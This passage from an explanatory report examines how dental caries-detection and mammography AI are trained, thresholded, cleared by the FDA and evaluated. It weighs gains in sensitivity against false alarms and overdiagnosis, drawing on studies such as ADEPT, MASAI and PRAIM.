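The arithmetic treats dentists as interchangeable, but real dentists are not. If one of the four marks far more lesions than the others, the union comes close to that dentist's own standard. The gap between the rules is still large in practice. When Tichý and colleagues combined their experts in groups of three, at least two experts marked 245 to 275 lesions, and only one marked another 180 to 306. On the same 100 X-rays, the union rule would have produced 1.7 to 2.2 times as many lesions as the majority rule. The gap was narrower in *Student Performance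 in Bitewing Caries Detection*, where at least two of three experts marked 132 lesions and only one marked another 51.

The rule also affects comparisons between software and dentists. In the Berlin test, a tooth counted as decayed if any one of the four labelling dentists had marked it. By that standard, the model found 75% of the decayed teeth, while seven other dentists found 36% on average. Six of the seven found fewer than a quarter of the early lesions. But a dentist with the same habits as the four labellers would mark only 40% of the shadows that each of them had a 40% chance of marking, and would seem to miss the rest. The model had an advantage because it had learned from labels made by the same rule. It also marked about 17% of the teeth on which none of the four had seen decay.

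Buyers of commercial software often can't find out which labelling rule the developer used for the training data. The Pearl and Overjet rules above apply to the test images. For Pearl's newer product for panoramic X-rays, Innolitics notes that the public FDA document describes how experts labelled the test images but not how the company obtained its training labels.

### How much dentists disagree

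In *AI in Dentistry*, Pearl's chief executive, Ophir Tanz (2026), uses disagreement among dentists to explain why his product is needed. He writes that the company asked 136 dentists to review 11 X-rays, and that they were never unanimous and agreed on any given pathology less than half the time. He doesn't describe the methods or define agreement, and he has a commercial interest in the result. Unanimity among 136 people is also hard to reach. If each dentist independently had a 99% chance of giving the standard answer, all 136 would give it only about a quarter of the time.

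Independent research supports the general point, though. Quintus and Schulze (2025), in *Intraoral vs. extraoral bitewing radiography for approximal caries detection*, mounted 80 extracted teeth in artificial jaws, X-rayed them, and asked 27 dentists to judge 120 surfaces between the teeth. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the dentists' agreement on ordinary bitewings was 0.28. When 24 of them reread the images at least a month later, each dentist's two readings correlated at 0.48 on average, so many disagreed with their own earlier ratings. The researchers then sliced the teeth and examined them under a microscope. For decay confined to the enamel, the dentists had a 54% chance of rating a decayed surface as more suspicious than a sound one, compared with 50% for guessing. Everyday agreement is probably better, because the study left out teeth with extensive decay.

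Dentists can also learn to agree. In *Evaluating AI diagnostic accuracy in approximal dental caries detection on bitewing radiographs* (Giannakopoulos, Kavadella and colleagues, 2026), two university specialists reviewed sample X-rays together, then separately labelled 1,540 tooth surfaces. They agreed on 1,478, but most of those were plainly sound and so easy to agree on. At least one specialist saw decay on 216 surfaces, and both saw it on 154 of these (71%). After discussing their differences, they labelled 193 surfaces as decayed.

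### Opinion, sectioned teeth and tissue

Dentists who apply the same standard can agree with each other even if that standard doesn't match the tooth, so researchers have to look inside the tooth to check it. Boldt, Schuster and colleagues (2024), in *Developing the Benchmark*, X-rayed extracted teeth in simulated jaws, set the decayed ones in resin, and ground them down until the deepest point of the decay was visible. Thirty examiners, ten of them students, had a sensitivity of 56.5% and a specificity of 95.6% on the X-rays, and did worst on enamel lesions. The researchers had also drilled small hollows into sound teeth, and examiners mistook 45% of these for decay.

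If dentists with this accuracy label the training images, many real lesions will be labeled as healthy tooth. Boldt and colleagues contrast dental AI with cancer imaging, where laboratory findings can confirm the labels. But examining ground-down teeth can't replace dentists' marks in training sets, because the teeth have to be out of the mouth, the resin treatment alone takes about twelve days, and a model needs thousands of images.

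Gonzalez-Valenzuela, Mettes and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of deep learning-based AI models for early caries lesion detection*, tested whether better labels would make a better model. They scanned extracted teeth with micro-CT, a high-resolution three-dimensional X-ray technique, and projected the decay it revealed onto ordinary X-rays. They then trained the same model on the same images with seven different sets of labels. Three sets came from individual dentists, and the others came from a majority vote, a weighted statistical vote, a discussion among dentists, and the scans.

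No version was significantly more accurate than another when judged against the scans, but the study was too small to rule out real differences between labelling methods. The version trained on majority votes found 21% of the lesions, the one trained on the dentists' discussion found 33%, and the one trained on the scans found 29%. Even the scan-trained version found only 9% of the lesions in the outer half of the enamel, perhaps because ordinary X-rays barely show them.

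The choice of reference had a much clearer effect. Every version trained on dentists' labels looked more accurate when the researchers judged it against the same kind of labels than against the scans. For example, 88% of the marks made by the version trained on one dentist's labels were correct according to those labels, but 61% were correct according to the scans. A company can therefore overstate its software's accuracy by testing it against readers with the same habits as those who labelled its training images.

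Tissue samples settle some of these questions, but not every medical label is based on one. According to *Machine learning in GI endoscopy*, software that classifies bowel polyps generally learns from laboratory analysis of the polyp, while software that finds polyps generally learns from marks people make on the images. Pathologists also disagree about early disease. *Progress in Medicine* (2015) cites a study by Joann Elmore and colleagues in which agreement was 96% for invasive breast cancer but only 48% for atypia, meaning abnormal-looking cells in a benign lesion. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma*, eight expert pathologists all agreed on only 424 of 792 suspected melanomas, and early melanomas were particularly difficult. Tissue labels therefore depend most on the pathologist's judgment in early disease, where overdiagnosis is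 most likely.

### Why labels rarely record what happened next

Even a perfect label describes an abnormality only at the time of the image or biopsy. As with tiny thyroid cancers, it doesn't show whether the abnormality will ever do harm. Adewole Adamson, a dermatologist, and Gilbert Welch made this point in a commentary quoted by Healthcare IT News. They define cancer as "a tumor destined to cause symptoms", and no single image can establish that a tumor will do so. *Simplified Artificial Intelligence Terminology for Pathologists* notes that a true gold standard would need extensive follow-up and clinical outcomes, which are costly to obtain, so expert opinion is often used instead.

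More money wouldn't solve the whole problem, because once a lesion is treated, nobody can see how it would have progressed. The lesions that clinicians leave alone are usually the ones they think harmless, so following only those would make lesions in general look safer than they are. Sectioning a tooth shows exactly how deep the decay went, but the tooth has to be extracted first, so it can't show whether the decay would have gone deeper.

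Better labels would require repeat X-rays of untreated lesions over several years, from patients who stay with the same clinic. The Berlin group had no such record for its own images. To estimate how fast decay advances in *Cost-effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence for Proximal Caries Detection*, Schwendicke, Rossi and colleagues (2020) took rates from earlier studies and adjusted them for the patient's age and risk group. By their formula, an untreated lesion in the inner enamel of a low-risk 12-year-old has about a 9% chance of reaching the dentin within a year, compared with about 5% at age 20. The formula uses only the lesion's depth from the X-ray.

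A model trained on single images can't tell a lesion that stopped growing years ago from one that is advancing if the two look alike. Diagnocat, the commercial program that Giannakopoulos and colleagues tested, displays a probability beside each mark. A patient could easily take 90% to be the chance that the tooth will get worse. If the software was trained on readers' marks, 90% is at best the chance that the readers would call the shadow decay. In the formula for the treatment threshold, such a score helps to estimate p but not B, the benefit of treatment.

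### The case for a fixed standard

Unaided judgement has the same gaps and is also inconsistent. Whether a patient is diagnosed with tooth decay can depend on which dentist reads the X-ray and, judging by Quintus and Schulze's results, on which day they read it. Software with fixed settings normally gives the same answer for the same image. Tichý and colleagues argue that the software can improve both accuracy and repeatability, and that even very experienced dentists would find it a useful second opinion. A fixed standard is also easier to correct. If a labelling rule turns out to be too inclusive, the developer can relabel the images, retrain the model and update the software in every clinic, which is much quicker than changing the habits of thousands of dentists.

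This is a good argument against arbitrary variation, but it doesn't do much about overdiagnosis. Adamson and Welch, quoted by Health Imaging, accept that machine diagnoses of early cancer will be more consistent than human ones, but say they "won't necessarily be closer to the truth". Uniformity also makes second opinions less useful. When two dentists make different mistakes, a second opinion can prevent an unnecessary filling, but if both rely on the same software, the second dentist will see the same mark. The standard is also fixed only within one product. A program trained on the Berlin rule and one trained on a three-of-four rule will classify faint shadows differently, and the patient is unlikely to know which one the clinic uses.

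Combining the readers' marks into a single answer also discards any record of their disagreement. In a newspaper article, Adamson and Welch argue that patients with an early cancer should be more optimistic if pathologists disagreed about whether it was cancer. *Assessment of a Diagnostic Classification System for Management of Lesions* reports that they suggest sorting training cases into three groups: those every pathologist calls benign, those every pathologist calls malignant, and those on which they disagree. With four dentists, the 40% shadow would fall into the disputed group 84% of the time. A program trained this way could tell the dentist that experts were likely to be split, which would be a reason to wait and take another X-ray later. But confirming that disputed lesions do less harm would require follow-up data that the labels lack.

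## How the alert setting trades missed disease for false alarms

The training labels shape the score a model gives to each shadow, but a dentist sees a mark only if the score exceeds the alert setting. Lowering the setting adds marks, and raising it removes them, without changing the model. In 2025, the American company VideaHealth let users of Videa Dental AI switch between a high-sensitivity and a high-specificity setting for tooth decay, according to its summary on the FDA website. The company added the choice without retraining the part of the model that finds lesions.

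### From a score to a mark

Suppose a model scores 1,000 tooth surfaces, 100 of which have enamel lesions. In this invented example, three alert settings give these results:

| Alert setting | Lesions marked (of 100) | Sound surfaces marked (of 900) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40 | 18 | 40% | 98% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 70 | 90 | 70% | 90% | 44% |
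| 0.2 | 90 | 270 | 90% | 70% | 25% |

Lowering the setting adds marks and removes none. Some of the new marks fall on real lesions, which raises sensitivity, and others fall on sound surfaces, which lowers specificity. Improving both at once takes a better model or a clearer X-ray. The setting matters most for mild disease, because faint shadows tend to score in the middle, while a deep cavity scores close to 1 and gets a mark at any of these settings.

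Developers often summarise a model's accuracy across all possible alert settings with a single number, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen decayed surface scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one. It depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing every score by 100 would leave it unchanged, as Van Calster and colleagues point out. But software that did this and marked only scores above 0.5 would never mark anything.

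### What happened when dentists used AssistDent

AssistDent, made by the British company Manchester Imaging, puts arrows on bitewing X-rays where it detects possible enamel lesions between the teeth. *The ADEPT study* (Devlin, Williams and colleagues, 2021) randomly assigned 23 dentists to read the same 24 bitewings with or without the arrows. Dentists who had the arrows could delete them or add their own. A panel of specialists had already identified 65 enamel lesions and 241 sound surfaces on the images.

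The dentists working alone found 44.3% of the lesions, and those using the software found 75.8%. Specificity fell from 96.3% to 85.4%. On average, a dentist with the software found 49 lesions instead of 29 and wrongly marked 35 sound surfaces instead of 9. Devlin and colleagues describe this as a 71% increase in sensitivity and an 11% decrease in specificity. Both percentages are correct, but the 11% makes the rise in false alarms look small, because the share of sound surfaces marked as decayed roughly quadrupled, from 3.7% to 14.6%.

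Three of the four authors had a stake in the product, two as directors of Manchester Imaging and one as its software manager. Their definition of a lesion also favoured the software, as in the Berlin test. A surface counted as decayed if any one of at least three specialists had marked it, and the company had labelled its training data by the same rule. The false marks fell on surfaces where no specialist had seen an enamel lesion, so they are harder to explain away, though some may have been real lesions that the whole panel missed.

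A dentist can also find more lesions by being readier to call a shadow decay. A standard statistical model gives a rough idea of how much this contributed. It assumes that a dentist's suspicion follows one bell curve for decayed surfaces and another of equal width for sound ones. Under this model, the dentists working alone would have found about 72% of the lesions if they had lowered their standard until they mislabelled 14.6% of sound surfaces. The dentists with the software found 75.8%. Most of the improvement could therefore have come from a lower standard, and only a little from telling decayed surfaces from sound ones more accurately. However, real readings may not follow bell curves, and dentists told to be less strict might not pick the shadows that are decay.

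### Weighing a found lesion against a false alarm

Devlin and colleagues chose almost all their bitewings because they contained at least one enamel lesion, so 21% of the surfaces had one. Suppose that in a practice only 10% do, or 100 in every 1,000. At the accuracy measured in the study, dentists working alone would find 44 of the 100 lesions and wrongly mark 33 sound surfaces. With the software, they would find 76 lesions and wrongly mark 131 sound surfaces. The share of marked surfaces that had a lesion (the positive predictive value) would fall from 57% to 37%.

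Whether the software helps depends on what the dentist does about a mark. Statisticians compare the options using net benefit:

Net benefit = TP/N − FP/N × t/(1 − t)

TP is the number of true positives, FP the number of false positives, N the number of surfaces examined and t the treatment threshold. The last term sets the weight of a false positive relative to a true positive, which is one-ninth at a threshold of 10% and one at 50%.

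At a 10% threshold, dentists working alone score 44 − 33/9, or about 40 per 1,000 surfaces, and dentists with the software score 76 − 131/9, or about 61. The table shows scores at other thresholds too, along with the scores for treating every surface without looking for decay. Treating nothing always scores zero.

| Treatment threshold | Treat every surface | Dentists alone | Dentists with software |
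|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82 | 43 | 73 |
| 10% | 0 | 40 | 61 |
| 24% | −184 | 34 | 35 |
| 50% | −800 | 11 | −55 |

The software stops helping at a threshold of about 24% because only about 24% of the extra findings it produces are real (about 32 true and 98 false). Acting on them is worthwhile only if a 24% chance of decay is enough to justify the treatment.

Fluoride varnish does little harm to a sound tooth, so its threshold is probably well below 24%, and the software helps. If the threshold for drilling is 50%, patients would be better off with no treatment than with drilling guided by the software. Some measures, perhaps including advice about brushing and sugar, are so safe that their threshold is below about 3%. For these, treating everyone scores better than using the software to choose whom to treat.

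Even the 50% row may overstate the value of drilling, because the formula counts every treated lesion as a benefit. Drilling an enamel lesion that fluoride would have halted does harm even when the diagnosis is right. If dentists drilled every surface they marked, they would do 207 fillings per 1,000 surfaces with the software and 77 without it, and 98 of the extra 130 would be in sound teeth.

Devlin and colleagues argue that the risk from false positives is minimal "provided clinicians follow guidelines" and don't fill teeth that have decay only in the enamel. Their study didn't record treatment, so it can't show whether the dentists would have followed the guidelines. They also cite an earlier study in which dentists trained in a visual scoring system for decay recommended overtreatment significantly more often. A later randomised trial examined how dentists' treatment choices respond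 to software marks.

### Newer accuracy results

Independent researchers have now tested some commercial products. Giannakopoulos and colleagues compared Diagnocat's marks on 1,540 tooth surfaces with labels agreed on by two specialists. The software found 141 of the 193 decayed surfaces and marked 77 sound ones as decayed, which gives a sensitivity of 73.1%, a specificity of 94.3% and a positive predictive value of 64.7%. About one mark in three was wrong by the specialists' standard. No dentist reviewed the marks, so the test measures the software's standalone accuracy.

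The reported positive predictive value for enamel lesions was lower still, at 42.0%. A mark counted as correct only if the software also got the depth right, so an enamel mark on a deeper lesion was an error even though the tooth was decayed. The software also seems to have marked 129 surfaces as both enamel and dentin lesions, since it marked 176 as enamel and 171 as dentin but only 218 in all. The chance that a surface with an enamel mark has some decay is therefore probably higher than 42%.

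The study also excluded X-rays with overlapping teeth or poor image quality, which are common in ordinary practice and harder to read. It tested only one alert setting, which counted findings the software rated at least 50% probable. Its results therefore can't show how many of the 77 false marks a 70% setting would have removed, or how many more real lesions it would have missed.

Larger reviews combine tests that used different settings. *Examining the diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence for detecting dental caries* (Arzani, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) covers 14 systematic reviews of 137 studies. Only 20 of the studies had published enough data to combine, and these gave a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90%. Arzani and colleagues conclude that AI's "use in clinical practice is justified" and calculate that a positive result means a 79% chance of decay. At that sensitivity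 and specificity, a 79% chance requires decay in about 30% of the cases tested. If only 10% had decay, the chance would be 49%.

*Dental AI Caries Detection* (Lee, 2026), an article on the website of the software vendor Overjet, cites a 2024 review in which positive predictive value ranged from 15% to 87%, depending on the patients and on where each research team set its detection threshold. The article also advertises that dentists using Overjet's software detected 32% more decayed surfaces. That matches the reader study summarised in Innolitics' *Overjet Caries Assist*, where sensitivity rose from 57.9% to 76.2%. Specificity fell from 99.3% to 98.4%, so the share of sound surfaces marked as decayed more than doubled, but only to 1.6%.

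Overjet's figures are much better than AssistDent's. This table applies each study's results to 1,000 surfaces, 100 of them decayed. The last row comes from the bitewing part of a second Overjet study, which the company submitted to the FDA for its 2023 clearance.

| Test of dentists without and with software | Sensitivity | Specificity | Extra true findings | Extra false findings | Share of extra findings that are real |
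|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistDent, enamel lesions only | 44.3% to 75.8% | 96.3% to 85.4% | 32 | 98 | 24% |
| Overjet, 2022 clearance | 57.9% to 76.2% | 99.3% to 98.4% | 18 | 8 | 69% |
| Overjet, 2023 clearance | 64.6% to 78.5% | 99.0% to 98.6% | 14 | 4 | 79% |

By the reasoning above, Overjet's software would still be useful with a treatment threshold of 60%, although this doesn't justify drilling enamel lesions. In the second study, sensitivity for enamel lesions alone rose from 61.8% to 77.6%. The bell-curve calculation also favours Overjet more than AssistDent. If the dentists in the 2023 study had merely lowered their standard to the same small extent, they would have found about 69% of the decay, compared with the 78.5% they found with the software.

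Some of the gap between the products may come from how the companies tested them. Overjet's consensus labels are a stricter reference standard than the any-expert labels in the AssistDent study. Overjet's standalone software test also covered about 22 surfaces per bitewing, compared with about 13 in the AssistDent study. Adding plainly sound surfaces raises specificity without improving anyone's judgement of the doubtful ones. It also makes decay rarer among the surfaces counted. If 3% of surfaces had decay instead of 10%, only about half of the extra findings in the last row would be real decay.

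### Who chooses the setting

The vendor usually chooses the alert setting, or at least the default, and can also make choices that users never see. For example, Overjet trained its software not to mark decay where teeth overlap heavily on the X-ray. The risk of false positives is high there, so Overjet accepted that the software would miss some lesions.

One common way to choose a setting is to maximise the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Van Calster and colleagues object that this treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally important, which is almost never true in medicine. They say developers should choose the threshold based on the medical consequences of each kind of error. AssistDent, for example, raises the Youden index from 0.41 to 0.61, so a developer using that rule would prefer the software whether the dentist planned to apply fluoride or to drill.

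If the scores were accurate probabilities of decay, rather than predictions of how dentists would label a shadow, a dentist could match the alert setting to the treatment, perhaps 10% for fluoride and 50% or more for drilling a deeper lesion. No single setting suits both, and most marks look the same whichever treatment the dentist is considering.

VideaHealth's switch lets the dentist choose between two decay settings, but the company's public summary gives a specificity only for the second (86.7%) and no sensitivity for either. A dentist can't use it to work out how many more false marks come with each extra lesion detected. Two dentists in the same building could also use different settings and show a patient different numbers of lesions on the same X-ray.

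Kayali, Golkari and Mathur (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Integrated with Intraoral Digital Imaging in Dental Caries Detection*, reviewed ten studies and found that most of the literature concentrates on how many more lesions dentists find with AI. They found little attention to decision thresholds, or to whether AI leads to over-detection and unnecessary treatment. When their quality checklist asked whether the benefits of the intervention outweigh its harms and costs, they answered "Can't Tell" for the AssistDent study.

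### What American clearance tests

The FDA reviews the evidence a company submits for the alert settings it wants to sell, but it doesn't choose the settings either. Dental detection software generally reaches the American market through the 510(k) process, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. For its 2023 version, Overjet used its own previous version as the comparison.

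The main evidence comes from reader studies, in which dentists mark stored X-rays with and without the software and the company compares their marks with a reference standard. In Overjet's 2023 study, 14 dentists read 330 bitewings and another 14 read 330 close-up X-rays of whole teeth. Each group reread its images four weeks later, with the software's marks switched to the half that had lacked them. The goal was to raise the dentists' sensitivity by more than 15%. This must mean a relative rise, since sensitivity on bitewings rose by 14 percentage points. The summary's comparison of the two versions lists no limit on how far specificity could fall, although it barely fell.

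The FDA cleared VideaHealth's 2023 product, Videa Dental Assist, even though its specificity for tooth decay fell short of the target in tests of the software alone, according to the summary on the FDA website. Decay was the only one of the product's disease findings to miss a target. VideaHealth reported that the software still did well enough to pass the reader study, in which 26 dentists read 378 X-rays. The dentists' score for detecting decay improved by 4.3%, which was statistically significant but the smallest gain among the ten types of finding tested.

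That score is higher when dentists are more confident about real lesions than about false marks. Like the area under the curve, it mainly measures how well they separate the two, not how many extra sound teeth they would mark in everyday work. VideaHealth used it again in 2025 to test the two alert settings. Twenty dentists scored higher with the software at either setting, which the company described as a clinical benefit. It reported no adverse events in either study, but the dentists were reading stored images, so their readings could not have led to needless fillings.

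None of these studies followed patients to see whether they had fewer cavities, fewer fillings or less pain. Clearance shows that the software helps dentists agree with a panel of other dentists, and testing on a varied set of images can rule out some bad products. Neither shows whether the extra lesions needed treatment.

In October 2025 the FDA received a petition to exempt several kinds of radiology software from 510(k) review under certain conditions, including the category that covers the Overjet and VideaHealth products. The petition came from Harrison.ai, a radiology software company, according to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. It would have let manufacturers decide for themselves which safeguards a new device needed. The FDA refused on 1 April 2026, citing variable performance and the risk of false results, according to Becker's Hospital Review's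 *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*.

The FDA answered that a past clearance doesn't prove a company can develop the next product properly. Over several years, it had put on hold every application it eventually cleared in one category of detection software, for reasons that included poor performance testing or results. The petition had also argued that radiologists would readily notice if a change made the software unsafe. The FDA disagreed, because a doctor often can't know whether a mark is right when deciding what to do about it. Its example was a screening mammogram, where only a biopsy may show whether a mark is a cancer. A dentist looking at a mark between two back teeth has a similar problem, because the surface there is usually hidden.

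## AI in breast screening and the question of overdiagnosis

In breast screening, a biopsy can usually settle whether a mark on the image is cancer, so researchers can count false alarms more confidently than on dental X-rays. They can also track which cancers appear later in women whose screen looked normal. Swedish researchers did both for more than 100,000 women and found that radiologists using AI detected many more cancers without raising more false alarms, so the main remaining doubt is overdiagnosis.

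### How the Swedish trial worked

Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 to have a mammogram every 18 months to two years, and two radiologists normally read each one. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in south-west Sweden to this standard double reading or to reading with AI support between April 2021 and December 2022. A computer assigned each woman after her mammogram, so neither she nor the radiographer knew her group. The radiologists knew because they could see the software's scores.

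The software, Transpara, from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, rates each examination's cancer risk from 1 to 10. In the procedure described in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), one radiologist read the examinations rated 1 to 9, and two read those rated 10. The software also marked suspicious areas in examinations rated 8 or higher, but the radiologists saw these marks only after reading the images without them. Limiting the marks to these examinations, about 30% of the total, was meant to prevent false alarms.

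The ratings sorted the women well. Among the first 39,996 women in the AI group, 306 received no rating, and the rest divided as follows:

| Rating | Women | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

The radiologists still made the decisions. They were told to recall women in the top 1% of risk for further tests, except for obvious false positives. They recalled 189 of the 490 women in this group, and 136 of those recalled had cancer.

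Lång and colleagues also expected the ratings to change how strictly the radiologists read. A radiologist who knows that cancer is very rare among low-rated examinations should need stronger evidence to recall a woman, and one reading a high-rated examination should need weaker evidence. The threshold therefore depended on both the alert setting and the radiologist's standard, which could change with the rating.

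Transpara was also trained on better labels than most dental software, including more than 10,000 biopsy-confirmed cancers. Some of these were traced back to earlier mammograms where the cancer was visible but radiologists had missed it. Such labels include some information about what happened after the mammogram, but not whether the cancer would have harmed the woman.

### More cancers, but no more false alarms

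The full results come from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, and the count of interval cancers from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*:

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Recalled for further tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled, no cancer found | 772 | 765 |
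| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Invasive | 270 | 217 |
| In situ | 68 | 45 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Swedish radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, a rise of 29%. With AI, they recalled 83 more women and found 76 more cancers, so the number of false alarms hardly changed. In the AssistDent study, by contrast, only about a quarter of the extra findings were real. The Swedish radiologists also did 44% fewer readings with AI, because most examinations needed only one reader.

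Most of the extra cancers were at an early stage. There were 58 more invasive tumours of two centimetres or less, and 46 more invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes. In situ cancers rose by half, an increase of 23 cases. Pathologists grade these by how abnormal the cell nuclei look, and the lowest grade is the least likely to become invasive. Of the extra cases, 12 had the highest grade, and the number with the lowest grade did not increase.

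### What happened over the next two years

If radiologists find a dangerous cancer earlier, it can't appear later as an interval cancer. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group without AI. The difference could easily be due to chance, since the true effect could be anywhere from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, or from about 33 fewer interval cancers to 17 more in a group of this size.

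Taken at face value, the counts show that radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening and that 11 fewer appeared over the next two years, leaving 65 more women with a cancer diagnosis in the AI group. A later screen would have found some of these cancers anyway, while the others would never have been diagnosed. The two kinds look the same after one round of screening, and because of chance alone, the true excess could be anywhere from about 10 to about 120.

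A drop of only 11 interval cancers doesn't mean that the other 65 extra cancers were harmless. In Ryser and colleagues' American model, a growing breast tumour causes no symptoms for an average of 6.6 years. If all 76 extra cancers were dangerous and began causing symptoms at a steady rate consistent with that average, only about 20 would have done so within two years. The expected number is slightly lower because women under 55 were due for another screen after 18 months. The trial's result is compatible with either 20 fewer interval cancers or no reduction.

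If the model's estimate that about 15% of all screen-detected cancers are overdiagnosed applied to these 76, roughly 12 would be harmless. The real share is probably higher, because two radiologists working without AI would have missed these cancers, and cancers missed that way tend to be smaller and slower-growing.

Splitting the cancers by type gives a better idea of where the excess lies. Luminal A is a subtype of invasive breast cancer that usually grows slowly and has a good outlook. Subtracting the published counts gives these differences between the AI group and the standard group:

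| Type of cancer | Found at screening | Interval cancers | Total after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive, other than luminal A | +21 | −16 | +5 |
| Invasive, luminal A or unclassified | +32 | +2 | +34 |
| In situ | +23 | +3 | +26 |
| All | +76 | −11 | +65 |

For the more aggressive invasive cancers, the increase in cases at screening nearly equals the decrease afterwards, as early detection should produce. Almost all of the remaining excess is luminal A or in situ. Overdiagnosis is most likely in those types, but they would also take the longest to surface if they were dangerous, so two years of follow-up can't distinguish overdiagnosis from early detection. The numbers in each row are small, and a few cancers either way would change the pattern.

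### Why a rise in sensitivity doesn't settle the matter

Gommers and colleagues reported that AI support raised sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5%. Nobody knows how many cancers the women really had, so the researchers used the cancers that came to light within the follow-up period:

Sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

Sensitivity, the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and interval cancers, is 338 / (338 + 82), or 80.5%, with AI and 262 / (262 + 93), or 73.8%, without it. A harmless cancer found at screening adds one to both the top and bottom of the fraction, which always raises it. If the software had only found 65 more cancers, all harmless, and the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93, sensitivity would still have risen to 327 / 420, or 77.9%.

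If the only extra cancers radiologists found with AI had been the 11 missing interval cancers, they would have found 273 cancers and left 82 to appear between screenings, a sensitivity of 76.9%. The remaining 3.6 percentage points of the reported rise come from the 65 cancers whose importance is unknown.

The in situ results show another weakness of the measure. Radiologists with AI found about 50% more in situ cancers, but sensitivity for them did not improve. Subtraction gives only 7 in situ interval cancers in the AI group and 4 in the standard group, for sensitivities of about 91% and 92%. In situ disease seldom causes symptoms, so cases that radiologists miss rarely come to light between screens. Despite the 92% sensitivity, radiologists in the standard group can't have found nearly all the in situ disease, since a similar group of women turned out to have at least 23 more cases.

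### The case for benefit and the case for caution

Gommers and colleagues conclude that health services may consider introducing AI-supported screening. They cite the time it saves radiologists and the lower numbers of certain interval cancers, which are the ones screening most needs to prevent. The AI group had 75 invasive interval cancers against 89 in the other group, 38 against 48 that were larger than two centimetres or more advanced, and 43 against 59 that were not luminal A.

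Each of these differences could be due to chance. If the software made no difference, a gap at least as wide as 43 against 59 would still arise more than one time in ten. The researchers designed the trial to rule out a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers, because single reading might cause radiologists to miss more cancers. They narrowly succeeded, as the plausible range extended to a rise of 18%. A trial designed to show a modest fall would have needed many more women.

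In the interim results, published in 2023, radiologists found 60 in situ cancers with AI and 38 without it. Nereo Segnan and Antonio Ponti wrote in an accompanying editorial, reported by The Hospitalist, that possible overdiagnosis should "prompt caution" about results that otherwise seemed to favour AI. Lång and colleagues agreed that the additional in situ cancers could be concerning, especially if they were low-grade.

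The full MASAI results partly address the concern about overdiagnosis, because low-grade in situ cancer did not increase. They also compare well with results from older detection software. Lång and colleagues cite a study in which that software raised in situ detection by 34% with no matching rise in invasive cancer, and other studies in which it increased false positives. In MASAI, invasive detection rose by 24% with AI. But even a high-grade lesion may never progress. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, notes that none of the three MASAI analyses included overdiagnosis or breast cancer deaths as an endpoint.

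### Germany, where radiologists chose when to use AI

PRAIM, the largest comparison outside a trial, ran in the German screening programme between July 2021 and February 2023 (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). It covered 463,094 women aged 50 to 69 and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. The research team included staff of Vara, which makes the AI software.

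Two radiologists read every mammogram, and each decided case by case whether to use Vara's viewer. The software labelled the least suspicious examinations "normal". For the most suspicious, a "safety net" activated only if the radiologist judged the images to be clear. It then showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. This order makes the software less likely to influence the radiologist's first judgement.

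The safety net appeared in 2,233 examinations, and radiologists changed their minds in 1,077. They recalled 541 of these women and found 204 cancers, 61 of them in situ. More than a third of those recalls led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with about 15% of recalls in the whole study.

Radiologists could choose which software to use, which made the two groups hard to compare. Some read the examinations labelled "normal" in Vara's viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest, which moved suspicious cases into the group without AI. The researchers had to abandon their original analysis plan and instead gave more weight to cases that were about equally likely to end up in either group, given which radiologists read them and whether the software had labelled them normal.

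After this adjustment, radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled 37.4 women per 1,000, compared with 38.3. Before adjustment, the recall rates were 44.5 with AI and 38.4 without it, so the finding that AI did not increase recalls depends on the adjustment. When the researchers tested the method on a sham intervention that should have had no effect, it gave a difference in cancer detection of less than 1%, which supports the method.

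In situ cancer accounts for more of the German increase than of the Swedish one. Its detection rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, while that of invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2, a change that could be due to chance. Among invasive cancers, low-grade tumours became more common and high-grade ones less common, falling from 0.8 to 0.6 per 1,000. Software can't change how many high-grade tumours women have on the day of the scan, so the shortfall must be due to chance, missed cancers, or a difference between the groups that the adjustment did not remove.

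Eisemann and colleagues leave the extent of overdiagnosis open until they have two to three years of follow-up. They suggest closely examining cases where the radiologist rejected a safety-net alert. Nobody acted on those alerts, so the cancers that later appear in these women would give some idea of what happens when the software's extra findings are left alone.

### Denmark, where false alarms fell

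The Capital Region of Denmark began using AI throughout its breast screening programme in November 2021. In *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening* (2024), Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues compared 60,751 women screened before the change with 58,246 screened after it. Recalls fell from 3.09% to 2.46% of women, and false positives from 2.39% to 1.63%. The share of women diagnosed with cancer at screening rose from 0.70% to 0.82%.

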